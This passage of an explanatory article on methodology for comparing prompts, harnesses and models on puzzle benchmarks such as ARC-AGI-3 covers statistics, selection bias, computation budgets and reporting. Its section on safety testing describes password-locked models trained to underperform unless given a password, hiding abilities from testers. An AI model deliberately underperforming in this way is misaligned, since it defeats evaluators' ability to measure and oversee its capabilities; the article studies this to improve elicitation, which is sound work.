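| GPT-4.1 on normal SudoKill, baseline against legal moves | 1/10 and 7/10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 against o4-mini on normal SudoKill, both with legal moves | 7/10 and 4/10 | 0.37 |

Luck can't explain the Tidy Tower result, though the test doesn't show whether the missing history or some other change in the set-up caused it. Luck is also unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's gain from the list, but it could easily explain GPT-4.1's lead over o4-mini, because a random split would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time.

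The claim that the list helped GPT-4.1 more than o4-mini depends on four scores, each subject to chance. GPT-4.1 gained 40 points more than o4-mini, but the margin of error on that difference is about 50 points either way. The reversal on SudoKill may therefore be due to chance.

The number of comparisons also matters. With two models, four changes and four columns of scores, the *PUZZLEPLEX* table allows 32 comparisons with the baseline. Even if no change had any effect, one or two of the 32 *p*-values could fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. A simple and rather strict correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0016. Seven of the 32 differences have *p*-values below this, all of them on Tidy Tower. GPT-4.1's gain on normal SudoKill does not. The evidence for that gain is stronger when the easy games are included, where the list raised its wins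 from 4 to 13 out of 20, with a *p*-value of about 0.01.

These calculations assume independent trials, but the SudoKill games probably weren't independent. In Long and colleagues' main tests, each pair of players played five boards twice each, taking turns to go first. If the prompting experiment did the same, each SudoKill score comes from five boards instead of ten, and a board that suits one player can affect two games.

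Using the same puzzles in both conditions can also be an advantage if the evaluator compares the results puzzle by puzzle. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 puzzles with one prompt and 24 with another. Fisher's test ignores the pairing and gives a *p*-value of about 0.3. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the puzzles that the model solved with one prompt but not the other. If the model solved the same 24 puzzles with both prompts and six more with the first, the *p*-value is 0.03. If it solved 16 puzzles only with the first prompt and 10 only with the second, the *p*-value is again about 0.3. The success rates are the same in both cases, so evaluators need to release the result for each puzzle.

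Detecting small differences requires many more puzzles than most of these experiments used. An evaluator needs nearly 400 independent puzzles for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 45% to 55%.

### Reporting the best of several prompts

Suppose an evaluator tries five prompts that would each solve half of all puzzles in the long run, and tests each on a different set of ten. The best of the five will score about 68% on average through luck alone, so an evaluator who reports only that prompt will claim a gain of about 18 points that doesn't exist. With 100 puzzles per prompt, the best score still averages about 56%.

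The ten Bridges prompts in *TopoBench* scored between 51% and 61% on 100 puzzles each. Ten equally good prompts could easily differ that much by chance, so the 61% score is weak evidence that its prompt is the best.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of puzzles and measure its success rate on another. In the example with five equal prompts, the winner's success rate would fall back to about 50% on the new puzzles. If the evaluator revises the prompt after seeing the second score, the second set has become part of the selection and a third is needed.

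Testing a new prompt only on puzzles the model failed with the old one can make the new prompt look better than it is. Suppose a model solves each puzzle half the time, and an evaluator keeps only the ones it failed. The model will solve about half of those on a second try with the same prompt, so a new prompt with no effect would seem to raise its success from 0% to about 50%. To avoid this, the evaluator should run the old prompt again on the selected puzzles.

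### Unequal computation

More computation often raises a score, whether it comes from the hundreds of calls in a tree search or the retries in the 8-puzzle study, but choosing which measure of computation to hold equal is difficult. Pendurkar and Sharon limited the number of steps each search could generate, assuming that steps are about the same length on average. That works for comparing search methods on one model, but reasoning models vary widely in how much they write. In *PUZZLEPLEX*, GPT-4.1 used about 1,600 tokens on average, o4-mini 4,500 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12,100. At those averages, giving each model the same number of calls would let Gemini use more than seven times as many tokens as GPT-4.1.

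Whether a difference in token use makes a comparison unfair depends on the question. If an evaluator compares two prompts on the same model, the difference could explain any gain, so the evaluator should either equalise the tokens or give the prompt that uses fewer tokens extra attempts. If the comparison is between two models, long reasoning may be part of one model's design, and cutting it short would handicap that model. Reporting both the score and the amount of computation is then more informative, preferably at several token limits.

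Monetary cost is a convenient common measure because it combines prompt tokens, output tokens and repeated calls. But prices depend on business decisions as well as computation, so a price cut would make a model look more efficient without changing the model. A report should also include the token counts.

### Unequal help

Evaluators can also favour a model by putting more effort into prompting it. If they try five prompts on one model and one on an equally good rival, with ten puzzles per prompt, and keep each model's best result, the first model will have an average lead of 18 points from chance alone. They may also find a prompt that really is better, but the rival might have gained as much from the same effort.

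The harness can also help a model. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, the player sees grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover what the controls do and what completes a level. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the benchmark doesn't specify whether a model receives images, symbols, a summary of the objects or a list of what changed since the last move. It also leaves memory, tools, planning and the number of model calls to the harness designer.

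In the extreme case, a harness can do all the solving itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts outside submissions, a harness built with as much human insight as possible scored 95.3% on the public games. A team of six agents that built a working model of each game scored 38.1%, at a cost of $18,000. A harness adapted from the agent program OpenClaw, with memory and code execution, scored 5.2%.

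The effect of a harness can vary widely between games. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of the game TR87 with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed by hand. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways.

The paper concludes that such harnesses work on games their designers have seen and don't carry over to others. But the researchers designed the harnesses for three other games when they had no access to the rest, so TR87 was apparently new to them too. The example therefore suggests that this harness carried over to some new games but not others. It still supports the paper's main worry, because a model's score would depend on which games happened to suit the harness.

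A model can also build its own tools. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against the game. Because the model wrote these programs itself, the result is much better evidence of its ability than a result from a harness that includes a finished maze solver. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* still treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people in the comparison group had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

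An evaluator can estimate how much a harness contributes by replacing the model with a weak model or a random player. If the score barely falls, most of it comes from the harness. The random player in *ChessArena*, which chose from the list of legal moves, served this purpose.

### How ARC Prize changed its rules

When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, it allowed no special harness on the official leaderboard. Every model received the same short system prompt and no tools, and could pass its own reply on to the next turn. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for this. A designer who knows particular games can prepare a harness for them, and a designer who knows only the general format can still add strategies that help only with this benchmark. In both cases, the score would partly measure the designer's intelligence.

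The scoring makes memory especially important. The credit a model earns for completing a level shrinks with the square of the number of actions it takes relative to a human baseline, so a model that takes twice as many actions earns 25%. A model that has to keep rediscovering the controls will therefore lose most of the credit even if it wins.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the shared official harness put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving GPT-5.6 Sol with only its past moves and short notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

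OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning between turns and used compaction, which summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. More computation therefore can't explain the gain. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each change, so we can't tell which one mattered more.

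This is the opposite of the result on Tidy Tower, where scores rose when the history was missing. The difference makes sense because a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to learn the rules from earlier turns, and the private reasoning contains the player's conclusions about those rules.

The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's new result of 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores came from different puzzles and harnesses as well as different models. OpenAI used the 25 public games with its own settings. Claude's figure, given in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), is an official score from hidden games and the shared harness. On that official test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude might also have scored higher with settings that suited it, and ARC Prize had tested it at only one reasoning level because time was short.

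It is unclear whether the public or the hidden games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the hidden set used for the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fit the older description. A score on one set can't be substituted for a score on the other.

ARC Prize now reports two conditions. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, including retained reasoning and compaction. GPT-6 Astra's results on the hidden games, published in September, show how much this choice matters:

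| Reasoning level | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

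With the adapter, the model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level and always cost less than with the Standard harness. The reasoning level hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, where the highest level was also the cheapest. An evaluator comparing reasoning levels would therefore reach opposite conclusions under the two harnesses.

With the Standard harness, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. That may be a real effect of how it kept its notes, but ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the table doesn't show how much another run would differ. Its policy also limits each run to $10,000, and all twelve of these runs exceeded that. Applying the limit to some models and not others would make the amount of computation unequal.

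The choice of harness also affects comparisons over time. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The July score came from the shared harness, and the September score matches GPT-6 Astra's result with the adapter. Astra's best score with the Standard harness, the closest equivalent to the July test, was 62.7%. So about 55 points of the 92-point rise remain with a roughly equivalent harness.

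By late November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its perfect score with a provider adapter. Scores this close to the maximum show a ceiling effect, which a less helpful harness might remove.

### One prompt for all, or the best for each

With a fixed prompt, anyone can rerun the test, add a new model and compare the result with the old ones, and nobody has to judge whether two teams worked equally hard on their prompts. Open-source harnesses make such reruns easier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes one called Inspect, which records the prompts and replies in each run.

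But the same prompt can suit one model better than another. The plain-text boards in *TopoBench* kept Gemini 3 Flash from showing much of what it could do on Bridges, and OpenAI's models lost reasoning that they normally keep. ARC Prize accepts this disadvantage because it expects a truly general system to cope with a minimal interface. A fixed prompt measures how well each model does under particular conditions, which is useful when those conditions resemble the ones in which people will use the models.

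The alternative is to find the best prompt for each model within the same budget. The evaluator might allow each model 20 candidate prompts, the same number of practice puzzles and the same number of tokens, then test each model's best prompt once on new puzzles. This method instead measures how well each model can do when someone makes a reasonable effort to get good results. That is closer to the model's capability, because a model no longer loses points for doing badly with one board format.

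Tuning prompts separately for each model takes more work than using the same prompt for all of them, and outsiders can't easily check that each model got equal effort. Twenty prompts from an engineer who has used one model for a year may work better than twenty from a newcomer to another model. An automatic search for prompts makes the effort easier to count, but the search program's prompts may suit one family of models better. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2025) used automatic prompt optimisation in *lmgame-Bench*, a set of video games including Tetris and Sokoban, to make the scores depend less on one person's wording.

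ARC Prize's Provider Adapter is a partial version of the second method. It lets each developer's memory features work as intended, but it doesn't search for the best prompt or give each model an equal tuning budget.

An evaluator with a small budget can test every model with every prompt from a short list fixed in advance. Each model's average score shows how well it does under typical conditions, and the full table of scores shows whether the ranking depends on the prompt. The choice of prompt hardly matters if one model leads on all of them, but if the ranking changes from prompt to prompt, a single score per model is not enough to determine which is better.

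### Why safety testers worry about low scores

The mistakes described so far mostly make a model or prompt look better than it is. In tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, underestimating the model is the greater concern. A developer may release a model partly because it failed such a test. If the test used a poor prompt, the model could still have an ability that nobody prepared for, and users may discover it after months of trying other prompts.

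METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, distinguishes real failures from spurious ones in its *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024). A spurious failure has a cause that a little more work could fix, such as a misunderstood answer format or a badly designed tool. Testers who read the transcripts can often find and remove these failures before drawing a conclusion from the score.

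Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on TR87, but a better harness raised its score to 97.1%, so the first score would have been a badly misleading measure of what the model could do with help. GPT-5.6 Sol improved with only two settings that OpenAI already offered to its customers, and a misuser could have turned them on without any special skill.

One reliable success proves that a model can solve the task in that set-up, provided the answer wasn't in the prompt or the harness. Failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model didn't succeed in the set-ups the testers tried. If a model solves none of 100 independent puzzles, its true success rate with that prompt is probably below 3%. But testers can't try every prompt, and the rate could be higher with one they didn't try.

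In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. A tester who never guessed the password could see a capable model fail any number of times. Fine-tuning the models on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability, which is why safety testers may retrain a model as well as prompt it. Failure after retraining still would not prove inability, because a different kind of training might succeed.

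Safety testers can still reach useful conclusions if they state how hard they tried. "The model failed with 30 prompts, two harnesses and 200 hours of work" is a claim that others can check and improve on. Showing how the score changed as the effort grew also helps. If the last week of work raised the score by ten points, the testers haven't found the limit, and a decision based on the score should allow for further gains.

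### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge a comparison between prompts or models:

- **The model:** its exact version, reasoning level, token limit and test date.
- **The prompt:** a complete sample for each condition, including the board format, any examples and the history at a later turn.
- **The harness:** everything it remembers, checks, corrects or calculates for the model, and the score of a random player in the same harness.
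- **The puzzles:** how the evaluator chose them, how many there were, which conditions shared them and how often each one ran.
- **The results:** the outcome for every puzzle, a margin of error, and separate counts of wrong answers, illegal moves, unreadable replies and technical failures.
- **The search for prompts:** how many the evaluator tried on each model, how much work went into them, and whether the final score comes from new puzzles.
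- **The computation:** calls, retries, prompt tokens, written tokens and cost for each condition.
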